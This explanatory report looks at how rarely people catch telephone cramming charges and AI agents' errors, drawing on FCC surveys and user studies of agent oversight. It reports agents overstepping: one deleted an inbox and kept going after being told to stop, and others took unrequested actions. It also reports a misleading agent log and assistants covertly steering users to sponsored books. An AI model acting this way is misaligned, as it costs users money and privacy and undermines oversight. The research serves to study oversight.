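The FCC's *Cramming*, a one-page graphic for the public, reports that only one victim in twenty may be aware of the charges. This figure, the best known, comes from a single survey the FTC commissioned for the Inc21 case. Interviewers phoned 1,087 of Inc21's customers, named the product on each customer's bill and asked whether they had agreed to buy it. The survey also established whether they knew the charge had appeared on their phone bill.

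| Product | Usual monthly price | People interviewed | Said they had not agreed to buy it | Knew about the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalYP (business listing) | $34.99 | 300 | 97.7% | 5.7% |
| NetOpus (business listing) | $34.99 | 201 | 95.5% | 7.5% |
| MetroYP (business listing) | $29.99 | 300 | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| JumPage (search advertising) | $39.99 | 200 | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| GoFaxer (internet fax) | $12.95 | 86 | 97.7% | 3.5% |

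Overall, about 5% knew about the charge, or roughly 54 people. The rest did not know, did not remember or declined to answer.

MetroYP, GlobalYP and NetOpus were the same business listing under different names, but customers were less than half as likely to know about MetroYP, which cost $29.99, as about the other two, which cost $5 more. This comparison rests on 8 people who knew about MetroYP, 17 who knew about GlobalYP and 15 who knew about NetOpus, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But the difference fits advice that was circulating in the business. When investigators searched Inc21's offices, they found a document in an owner's drawer that warned against charging more than $29.95 a month. The document said that the average small business takes such a charge for part of its phone costs and "does not review for five months." Five months at that price comes to almost $150.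 The owner said that the document came from a competitor and that he had never read it.

The survey is strong evidence that people had not agreed to the charges. Trained interviewers asked about a named product, and the company offered no survey of its own in reply. In a separate check, the court had Inc21 write to 10,924 current customers to ask whether they had agreed to buy, with a warning that the service might stop if they did not answer. Only 36 wrote back to say they had agreed.

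The awareness figure is less reliable. The person who answered the phone at a small business may not have been the one who paid the bills, so some businesses that seemed unaware may have known. For GoFaxer, the interviewers reached only 8% of the customers they tried, largely because 58% of the numbers no longer worked. The FCC also used the survey in estimating that cramming affected 15 to 20 million households a year, although most of the people interviewed were business customers of one unusually brazen company.

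The largest problem with the figure is that it only shows how many customers knew about the charge on the day of the call. Customers who had noticed earlier and cancelled, possibly many of them, may no longer have been on the list. According to a former manager whom Alsup cites, Inc21 billed around 20,000 customers a month for GlobalYP and received about 90 complaints a week about unauthorised billing across all its products. That is about 4,700 complaints a year, or nearly a quarter of GlobalYP's monthly customer count. Some of these complaints concerned other products, and some people probably complained more than once. Even so, the share of victims who eventually noticed may have been several times higher than 5%. The survey supports the narrower claim that, at any given moment, nearly everyone paying for these products was unaware of it.

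Some investigators counted how many people had used the service they were billed for, which does not depend on anyone's memory. In one FCC investigation, only 20 of the 17,384 people billed for a service had used it. In another, 22 of 18,571 people had used the long-distance service on their bills. These figures show that almost nobody wanted the services, but some people who never used them may have known about the charge and been trying to get their money back.

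### Who did notice

Large organisations also missed unauthorised charges on their phone bills, even though they employ people to check invoices. The Senate Commerce Committee found that crammers had placed charges for services such as voicemail on at least 80 of AT&T's own telephone lines, in some cases for 18 months. AT&T was one of the companies that printed such charges on other people's bills. Banks and property companies found charges on the lines that served their alarms and lifts. A large organisation may have thousands of lines, and nobody is responsible for knowing what each one should cost.

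Some of these organisations paid auditors to check their bills. The US Postal Service would have paid more than $500,000 in unauthorised charges if it had not hired one. Seven auditing firms told the committee they had found cramming at between 65% and 100% of their clients. The bills evidently contained enough information for an auditor to find the charges, but a household paying an extra $15 a month can't hire an auditor.

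Many customers did eventually notice. Over eight months in 2010, more than 200,000 people called one group of related sellers to cancel, saying they did not understand, remember or authorise the charges. Over the same period, telephone companies passed on only about 2,750 complaints to those sellers, about one for every 73 calls. The FCC received 2,516 cramming complaints nationwide that year. Telephone companies still cited their low complaint rates when regulators and reporters asked about cramming.

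The charges that lasted tended to be small, to recur every month and to look like they belonged on a telephone bill. The Senate Commerce Committee put the typical charge at between $10 and $50, and the FCC found that some were as low as $1.99 a month. Sellers used labels such as "voicemail", "service charge" or "calling plan". After a few months, a recurring charge becomes part of the usual total, so a customer who checks only whether this month's bill resembles last month's will find nothing wrong, even though each bill is another chance to notice the charge.

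Cramming victims also had less information to help them notice a charge than the subscribers in the study by Einav and colleagues, who had signed up for something and could remember it if they thought about it. Many telephone customers did not know that other companies could add charges to their bill. The FCC concluded from complaints it received that people often took months or years to find a charge, if they found it at all; one person paid for two years before noticing.

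### Clearer bills, and fewer charges to read

Telephone companies listed these charges on the bill. Since 1999, the FCC had required them to organise bills clearly, separate charges by company, highlight any new company and describe each charge fully and accurately. Some of the vague labels probably broke these rules, but usually no one could enforce the rules until a customer noticed the charge. Inc21 collected its $37 million after the rules had been in force for several years.

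A charge could comply with the rules and still be hard to find. One customer wrote to a member of Congress about an 11-page telephone bill, and after 18 months another found a charge in the last pages. Some people paid their bills automatically. Others read their bills and paid the charge anyway, because they assumed they owed it if it was on the telephone bill.

In its 2012 order, the FCC tried to make the charges easier to see. Landline companies had to list charges from sellers other than telephone companies in a separate section of the bill, with a separate total. Companies that already let customers block such charges had to say so on every bill, on their websites and when they signed up a new customer, but the FCC did not require companies to offer blocking. These changes helped people who looked at the bill. Blocking could protect those who didn't, but only if they had read the notice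 and asked for it. Consumer groups and state officials wanted the FCC to ban most outside charges or to require the customer's consent before any could appear. The FCC put off a decision on consent and asked for more evidence. The new rules did not cover mobile phones, although their share of cramming complaints had risen from 16% in 2008–10 to 30% in 2011.

Other changes removed the charges themselves. Vermont banned most outside charges on landline bills in May 2011, after an investigation by its attorney general found that 89.5% of them were unauthorised. In March and April 2012, Verizon, AT&T and CenturyLink announced that they would stop billing for many outside services, including the web hosting, voicemail and email products that had caused many complaints. Some smaller telephone companies had stopped years earlier. These decisions benefited customers equally, whether or not they read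 their bills. The FCC was not convinced that the changes were enough, because the three large companies still planned to carry some outside charges.

### Small charges on payment cards

Similar frauds have occurred on payment cards. In 2010 the FTC brought a case against defendants who had placed charges of between 20 cents and $10 on the cards of more than a million people. If two minutes of a cardholder's time is worth 67 cents, as in the earlier example, the cardholder could suspect that a 20-cent charge was wrong and still sensibly ignore it. A 20-cent charge on a million cards would bring in $200,000.

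Banks and card companies look for suspicious payments themselves, which gives cardholders some help that telephone customers lacked. In US government surveys of identity-theft victims, people have most often learned of the theft when their bank or card company contacted them, and less often by spotting a strange charge themselves. But the surveys can count only people who know that someone misused their account. They probably miss very small charges most often, since neither the bank nor the customer has much reason to investigate them.

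A bank's checks may also be less useful when an AI agent makes the mistake, because they are designed to flag payments that the cardholder probably didn't make, such as a sudden purchase in another country. The unwanted delivery club from the earlier example charges $4 to the customer's own card, using details that their agent entered on an ordinary shopping site. If the bank asks whether the customer recognises the shop, they will remember the water filters and say yes.

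## How often people catch an AI agent's mistakes

Bank and telephone records show how people deal with charges but not how they deal with an agent, so researchers have planted mistakes in an agent's work and measured how often people caught them. The rates ranged from about one in seven to three in five. Much of the difference seems to depend on how clearly people could see what the agent was doing and how many harmless actions they saw for each harmful one.

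### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, shortly before it made its automated check the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

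Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped just 6 that the check had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

The check's false alarms matter too, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same system, reports that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It also reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what someone wanted. Anthropic warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high, but the testers' results suggest that such review is rare.

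Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval prompts. But testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Nor does it explain why testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work.

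In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action. That isn't necessarily careless, because most of the actions are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably disagreements about how to do the job rather than dangers the user spotted. Still, they show that people will push back when asked about something they have a view on, which is easier with a plan because it describes the work in terms they care about instead of as computer commands.

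Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. Experience may also change how people supervise. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual.

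Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to catch a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent acted without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. (A few reports involved both problems.) For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

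The 13.6% figure may not hold for someone approving a grocery order, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the company would not let them damage anything in a test environment. Anthropic also designed the comparison itself, and it was defending a product change. Its data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

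A prompt to pay $23.80 for water filters is also much easier to understand than a computer command. But people can stop reading easy prompts too, so the decline over a session is probably a better guide to consumer agents than the overall rate.

### Everyday errands

Few experiments have tested ordinary consumers on the errands that personal agents run, and those few used invented situations and single sessions. The closest to everyday use is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

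One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action by the agent. They blocked 59.6% of the actions they hadn't requested, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The prompts showed the amount, recipient or data involved in plain language, and people spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

What they let through varied a good deal:

| Unrequested action | Share of 34 people who allowed it |
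|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Many people would welcome the call to the airport. Excluding it, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. Someone who allowed the insurance may also have noticed that it was extra and decided that $12 was a fair price, so the share blocked may understate the share noticed. People allowed 94% of the actions that the tasks required, so they were not refusing things at random.

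But people sometimes approved actions they did not want. Another group answered questions about particular actions, then wrote standing rules for the agent before the day began. They mostly told it to ask them each time. The agent went on to ask permission 56 times for an unrequested action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these requests. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context, but probably not all of them did. This group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the group that had to approve each action individually, yet people in both groups reported feeling highly in control.

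Emails may be harder to check than purchases, because a well-written email gives the reader no reason to stop and check it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 American adults to write a message or a social media post in an invented situation, such as answering their mother's question about work. The participants then read an agent's version and said which they preferred. Every agent version revealed something sensitive, such as confidential company information in the reply to the mother. Nobody had told the participants that the study was about privacy.

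Nearly half of participants (48%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to share them. By these ratings, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the messages participants had written. It would have been 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's version had sent it, and 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the agent's version. Only 28% of participants chose their own version and mentioned privacy as a reason. Most of the others talked about tone or wording, and some of them avoided the leak only because they found the agent's style too stiff or too showy.

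The models that wrote the agent's drafts are now old. Newer models may leak less, but they also write better, which could make the remaining leaks easier to miss.

People seem better at checking an agent's result than the assumptions behind it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent's log and a live view of its browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

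Adding a pizza to an online basket went better, with one failure in nine attempts. In that case, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the agent's log that the basket held three items and believed it, but the basket held only two. The sample is tiny, and the participants already knew how agents work. Still, the case shows that an agent's own account of a task can mislead even a user who reads it.

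Involving people earlier helps with some errors. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. Some could edit the agent's plan, help carry it out, or both. Their involvement fixed some faulty plans and some execution mistakes, but it took considerable mental effort and made the plan worse in some tasks. People also did not learn when to trust the result, possibly because the agent's wrong plans sounded reasonable.

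Sometimes people cannot recognise a mistake until they see it happen. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand. They realised they had a preference only when they saw the agent going against it, and then they stepped in. Someone who isn't watching learns about the brand when the parcel arrives, when the toothpaste may not be worth returning.

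### Errors that look like success

An agent's error is a silent failure if it produces no warning and looks like success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people who could program in Python found such errors. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's work was correct in two tasks, failed a test that everyone had to run in another two, and contained an error but passed the test in the remaining two. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

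Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent failures (39%). They noticed about four more but could not fix them, which would put the share noticed at about 45%.

In one task, the agent had to add up a club member's charges, but its program ignored refunds. A member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund should owe nothing, but the program would output $50. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error. Testing exposed it only if participants thought to try a refund.

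In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's work beyond the compulsory test, such as by trying an example of their own or asking the agent to look again. But they produced evidence that could have revealed the error in only 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at the evidence without understanding what it meant. Most of the missed errors were therefore missed despite an extra check. Asking the agent to "check the code" is easy and feels responsible, but the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

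Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed or failed to fix an error (79%), they rated their confidence that the work met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the silent failure and 4.12 when they hadn't. Their confidence hardly changed in the remaining tasks, after they had seen their results. Time spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

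Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent failures, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a problem for consumer agents, because people have the most reason to delegate tasks they don't know how to do. Someone who has never compared insurance policies is a beginner at checking an agent's choice of policy, even if they have used the agent for many other tasks.

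A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent failures (50%) that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and two more fixes would have tripled the rate. Overall, the fix rate did not differ between silent failures that came before a visible one and those that came after. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, which seems right.

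*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues) found in an experiment with 577 people that those who saw an AI tool make more errors used it less. But people can adjust only to the errors they see. A silent failure looks like a success to the user, so it may make them trust the agent more. If it does, silent failures would become harder to catch in the long run.

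The 39% average could have been very different if the researchers had chosen other tasks or errors. Participants fixed 75% of the failures in the billing task and 8% of those in the hardest one.

### Watching an agent shop

Dark patterns are interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box that is already ticked. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how people dealt with these designs when working alone and when supervising an agent. Their 22 participants each visited 16 imitation shopping, video and social media sites, with a different dark pattern on each. They did the tasks on eight sites themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator doing the task and could skip the task if they disagreed with what it was doing.

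People who supervised the agent were better at avoiding ten of the designs, equally good with four and worse with two. The average avoidance rate across all 16 rose from 72% to 85%. Part of this increase came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five, so those five are a better test of what people contributed.

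| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced sharing of personal information | 25% | 50% |
| A sign-up that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

On average, people avoided these five tricks 54% of the time when supervising an agent and 33% of the time when working alone. Each percentage in the table is a rough estimate because it is based on only 10 to 12 people. The result for the ticked box is encouraging for the water-filter buyer, whose agent fell for the same trick, but two of the AI models in the study mentioned in their output that the box was ticked and still left it ticked.

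Although supervisors avoided more of the designs, they noticed fewer. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. With 22 participants, that gap could easily be chance, but the interviews support it. Several participants had looked only at the product the agent picked. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Following the agent also left them less attention for the page. Eight described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its browser, and 13 said they had to guess why it was making its choices.

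Supervisors often avoided a trick without recognising it because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is a sensible precaution, but outside the laboratory the task would still need doing. It also works only if the agent does something that looks odd, so it doesn't protect users when an agent picks a poor bargain without doing anything unusual.

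People may do much worse when the agent is working against them. In an experiment with 303 participants, only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### Noticing without being able to stop it

Even a user who notices a mistake at once may not be able to prevent the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 real incidents involving agents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, because the agent acted faster than anyone could react or didn't pause for approval. In another category of 42 incidents, somebody recognised the problem and tried to step in but could not regain control, most often because the agent carried on after the user objected.

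Yan recounts one such case. A safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

Like complaints, these counts mostly leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. But they show that a detection rate overstates how much noticing protects users. An experiment that records a refusal as a success also assumes that the agent obeys the refusal.

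### How the laboratory differs from home

In all the experiments with planted mistakes, participants had the agent's work in front of them and some reason to look at it. Most were paid, and they had little else to do. The experiments therefore mainly measure whether people recognise a mistake while looking at the agent's work. At home, the user may never open the log. A user who would recognise 60% of mistakes but looks at only a third of the agent's actions will catch about 20% of the mistakes.

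Mistakes were also far more common than they would be with an agent worth paying for. In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions went beyond the request. Four of the six coding tasks contained an error, and every one of Tang and colleagues' websites contained a trick. Participants can become suspicious under these conditions. In the coding study, they fixed 28% of silent failures in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their earlier results, which is feedback that consumers don't get. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

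Anthropic's experiment is closer to normal use in this respect, because each tester saw only one dangerous command among ordinary ones. It also had the lowest catch rate for an honest agent's actions. But its commands were harder to read than Yan's plain-language prompts, so we can't tell how much of the difference in catch rates came from danger being rarer.

Other features of the experiments probably made people look worse at catching mistakes than they are. Working out that a program ignores refunds takes more skill than reading a receipt. In a more comparable task from Tang and colleagues' study, the website slipped an extra item into the shopping basket, and 70% of the people who did the shopping themselves noticed and removed it. Participants were also spending pretend money and pursuing somebody else's goals. One of the programmers said the tasks felt unimportant and they would have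 checked more if the stakes had been high. People know their own wishes better than a researcher's instructions, although they can forget what they asked for.

The coding results probably understate how often people catch a plain mistake in a purchase when they are actually reading what the agent did. A rate of roughly 60% to 70%, as in the simulated day and the shopping basket, is more believable. That rate is almost certainly too high as an estimate of the share of an agent's mistakes its user will catch in an ordinary month, because the user will not read most of what the agent does.

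The experiments were also too short to show what happens after months of good service. Anthropic's testers were down to about 5% after 50 prompts in one session. A household's agent might take weeks to send that many, and the gaps could give people time either to recover their attention or to get used to an agent that is nearly always right.

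## Harms that careful checking does not reveal

Someone who looked closely enough could have found nearly all the mistakes in these experiments. But checking the hotel booking from the first section would not reveal that the agent chose a $190 room over an equally good $160 one because of a commission. To judge that booking, the user would have to know what a better agent would have booked for the same trip. Users lack that comparison whenever an agent brings back a single price, product or summary.

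Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define the influence of a commercial arrangement as a difference between two probabilities, for the same user and the same request:

influence = P(product chosen, with the arrangement) − P(product chosen, without it)

Suppose an agent would send 20 of every 100 travellers to a hotel on its merits, but sends 60 once the hotel pays a commission. If those 60 include the original 20, the other 40 would have stayed elsewhere without the commission. None of the 60 can tell which group they are in, because each saw only one recommendation and all received the same confirmation email.

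A user can make the comparison by repeating the search, but that is the work they gave to the agent. If the search takes 40 minutes, that time is worth $13.33 at the $20 an hour used earlier, and a user with no reason to be suspicious won't expect to save that much.

### Repairs and financial advice

People bought things they couldn't judge long before AI agents existed. Economists call a product or service a credence good if customers can't tell, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. For example, if a mechanic replaces a filter that only needed cleaning, the car runs well and the bill looks plausible, so the owner can't tell that the replacement was unnecessary.

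Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, provided the missing comparison by taking laptops with the same fault to many repair shops. They bought 12 identical laptops in perfect condition and loosened the memory modules in each so that it wouldn't start. Pushing the modules back in fixes the fault. Of 30 repair shops they later surveyed, 28 said the fault was easy or very easy to diagnose.

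Kerschbamer and colleagues had helpers take the laptops to shops in five German cities. The 24 shops that received no hint about the cause charged €38.21 on average, with prices ranging from nothing to €96.25. A quarter of them charged €15 or less, and another quarter charged more than €59.50. Shops typically charge about €36 for a diagnosis, and this repair takes no further work, so the researchers treat anything above that as a sign of mistreatment. By this rough standard, 42% of the shops charged too much. A real customer would have had only a working laptop and one bill to judge by, so one who paid €96.25 would not have known that another shop charged nothing.

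Knowing a little about the problem did not help. The laptop beeped when it failed to start, and websites list faulty memory and a faulty main board as the possible causes of this kind of beep. Customers who told the shop the correct guess paid €44.85 on average, which is not statistically different from what customers who said nothing paid. Those who told the shop the wrong guess paid €67.10 on average, even excluding one shop that charged €450. Other customers said the shop could go ahead without asking if the repair stayed below a certain price. With a limit of €200, the average price was €86.86, more than double the average when customers gave no limit. With a limit of €50, it was €47.09, and about a third of the shops exceeded the limit.

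If a user gives an agent a budget and the agent tells a seller how much the user is willing to spend, the seller may raise the price. The user will see only that the purchase came in under budget.

Customers' ratings contained some useful information. In a later test at 58 shops in Berlin, the better-rated half charged an average of €43.48 and the worse-rated half €59.52. Reviewers mostly wrote about friendliness and whether the repair had worked, which they could judge. Shops that did well on these also tended to charge less. But among reviews that the website Yelp considered less reliable, more positive ratings were associated with higher prices.

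Financial advice is even harder to judge, because the results take years to arrive and depend on the market. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisers. The advisers pushed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. In a summary of the study, Schoar (2015) reported more than 250 visits in the Boston area. Advisers encouraged clients to buy index funds, which are usually cheap, in only 7.5% of the sessions, and strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50%.

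Suppose a client with $100,000 follows this advice and pays an extra 1% a year in fees. If the market rises by 7%, the account grows by about $6,000 instead of $7,000. The client sees a gain and may well thank the adviser.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents did all the buying and selling. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered to trade their belongings, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled over more than 500 items without consulting the employees.

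Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners met to exchange the goods.

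The stronger model, Opus, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People with the stronger model also completed about two more deals. In the market that counted, participants bought an average of 2.7 items and sold 2.7, so at these rates a weaker agent would have cost them about $14, not counting the deals it failed to make. The true figure could be lower, because the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Opus may have found better opportunities rather than bargained better.

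Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made, but that could easily be chance. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results with Opus higher and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

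They also saw the results of all four markets side by side before ranking them. They didn't know which model had represented them, but they could compare what different agents had obtained for the same belongings. Real users don't have this advantage, because they see only the one result their agent obtained.

The ranking reflects what participants preferred as well as what they noticed. A participant may have seen that one set of deals was cheaper and still preferred the set that included a bike. With only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference for the stronger model. The participants were colleagues who volunteered and presumably knew more about AI models than most people do. Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth paying for.

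Participants' instructions did little to get them better prices. Those who told their agents to bargain hard sold items for about $6 more, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found that the instruction had no clear effect on what they earned. They also did not pay less for what they bought.

One agent did make a mistake that anybody would notice. It bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

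### Recommendations with a sponsor

The weaker agents in Project Deal tried to get good prices but were less successful. An agent can also have instructions to steer users, which means moving their choices toward what benefits someone else. Several experiments have measured how often people notice steering.

The largest study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an AI assistant based on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, and the groups differed in how the search page or assistant promoted them.

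| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

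Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and each person's score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero. The group's score is the average over everyone in it.

Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page had almost no effect. Talking to an assistant made little difference by itself, but telling the assistant to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 points compared with the neutral assistant. So of every 61 people who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive assistant, about 34 would probably have chosen another book if the assistant had described them all evenly.

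Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive assistant reported noticing any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the assistant hid its intent. People who suspected the openly persuasive assistant identified the books it was promoting with 80% accuracy. Hiding the promotion made the assistant less persuasive, but it still got about twice as many people to choose sponsored books as the search page did.

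The assistants relied heavily on underselling the other books, either by adding warnings and reservations or by describing them flatly. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The more an assistant ran down the alternatives, the more likely the user was to choose a sponsored book, although the experiment did not vary these techniques separately and so can't prove that they caused the choice. Outright false claims were rare. A reader who fact-checked every sentence would usually have found nothing wrong, because the problem was that the assistant had left out good things about the other books.

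This may also explain why labels did so little. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could have been chance, even though participants had an explicit warning as well as the labels. Users can see from a label which book is sponsored, but not that the assistant has been talking down the others. Some assistants presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Similarly, Germany began requiring financial advisers to explain in detail how they are paid, and according to Schoar this had no noticeable effect, because it is easy to give clients more information than they can understand.

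The experiment measured influence and did not show that anyone was worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and participants weren't spending their own money. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After learning about the promotion, about 5 percentage points fewer of those who had faced a persuasive assistant wanted to keep theirs. Real sponsors may sell worse or more expensive products, and the study can't be used to estimate how much people would lose by choosing them. It also covered only one shopping session, and participants were told not to look the books up elsewhere.

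People also miss advertising when they aren't shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks like drafting a cover letter or planning meals. For some of them, the chatbot mentioned products in its answers, nearly eight times per conversation on average. In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". For some participants, a "Sponsored" link appeared below each answer that contained an advertisement. About half of these participants did not notice the link, and only a few clicked on it.

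People rated answers from the stronger of the two models tested as more helpful and credible when they contained unlabelled advertisements. But in a separate test with standard questions, an AI grader gave lower marks to the version with advertisements. Users' satisfaction may therefore be a poor measure of how advertising affects answer quality. The chatbot advertised whenever a product was even slightly relevant, so rarer advertisements might be harder to spot.

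*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Liao, Sun and Evans, 2026) reports similar evidence for search engines that summarise their results with AI. In an experiment with 303 people, participants were less likely to recognise advertisements inside the summary, even with a disclosure. Those who didn't recognise them were more interested in buying.

These experiments show what assistants could do, but the main products were more restrained when Qiu and Mei reviewed them in May 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot put labelled advertisements below their answers, while Google also placed some inside its AI summaries in certain markets. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that auctioned places within the text of its answers. Tang and Shin (2026) point out in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that OpenAI says it will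 not let advertising change ChatGPT's replies. Users cannot easily check this promise, because a reply changed by advertising could look the same as any other.

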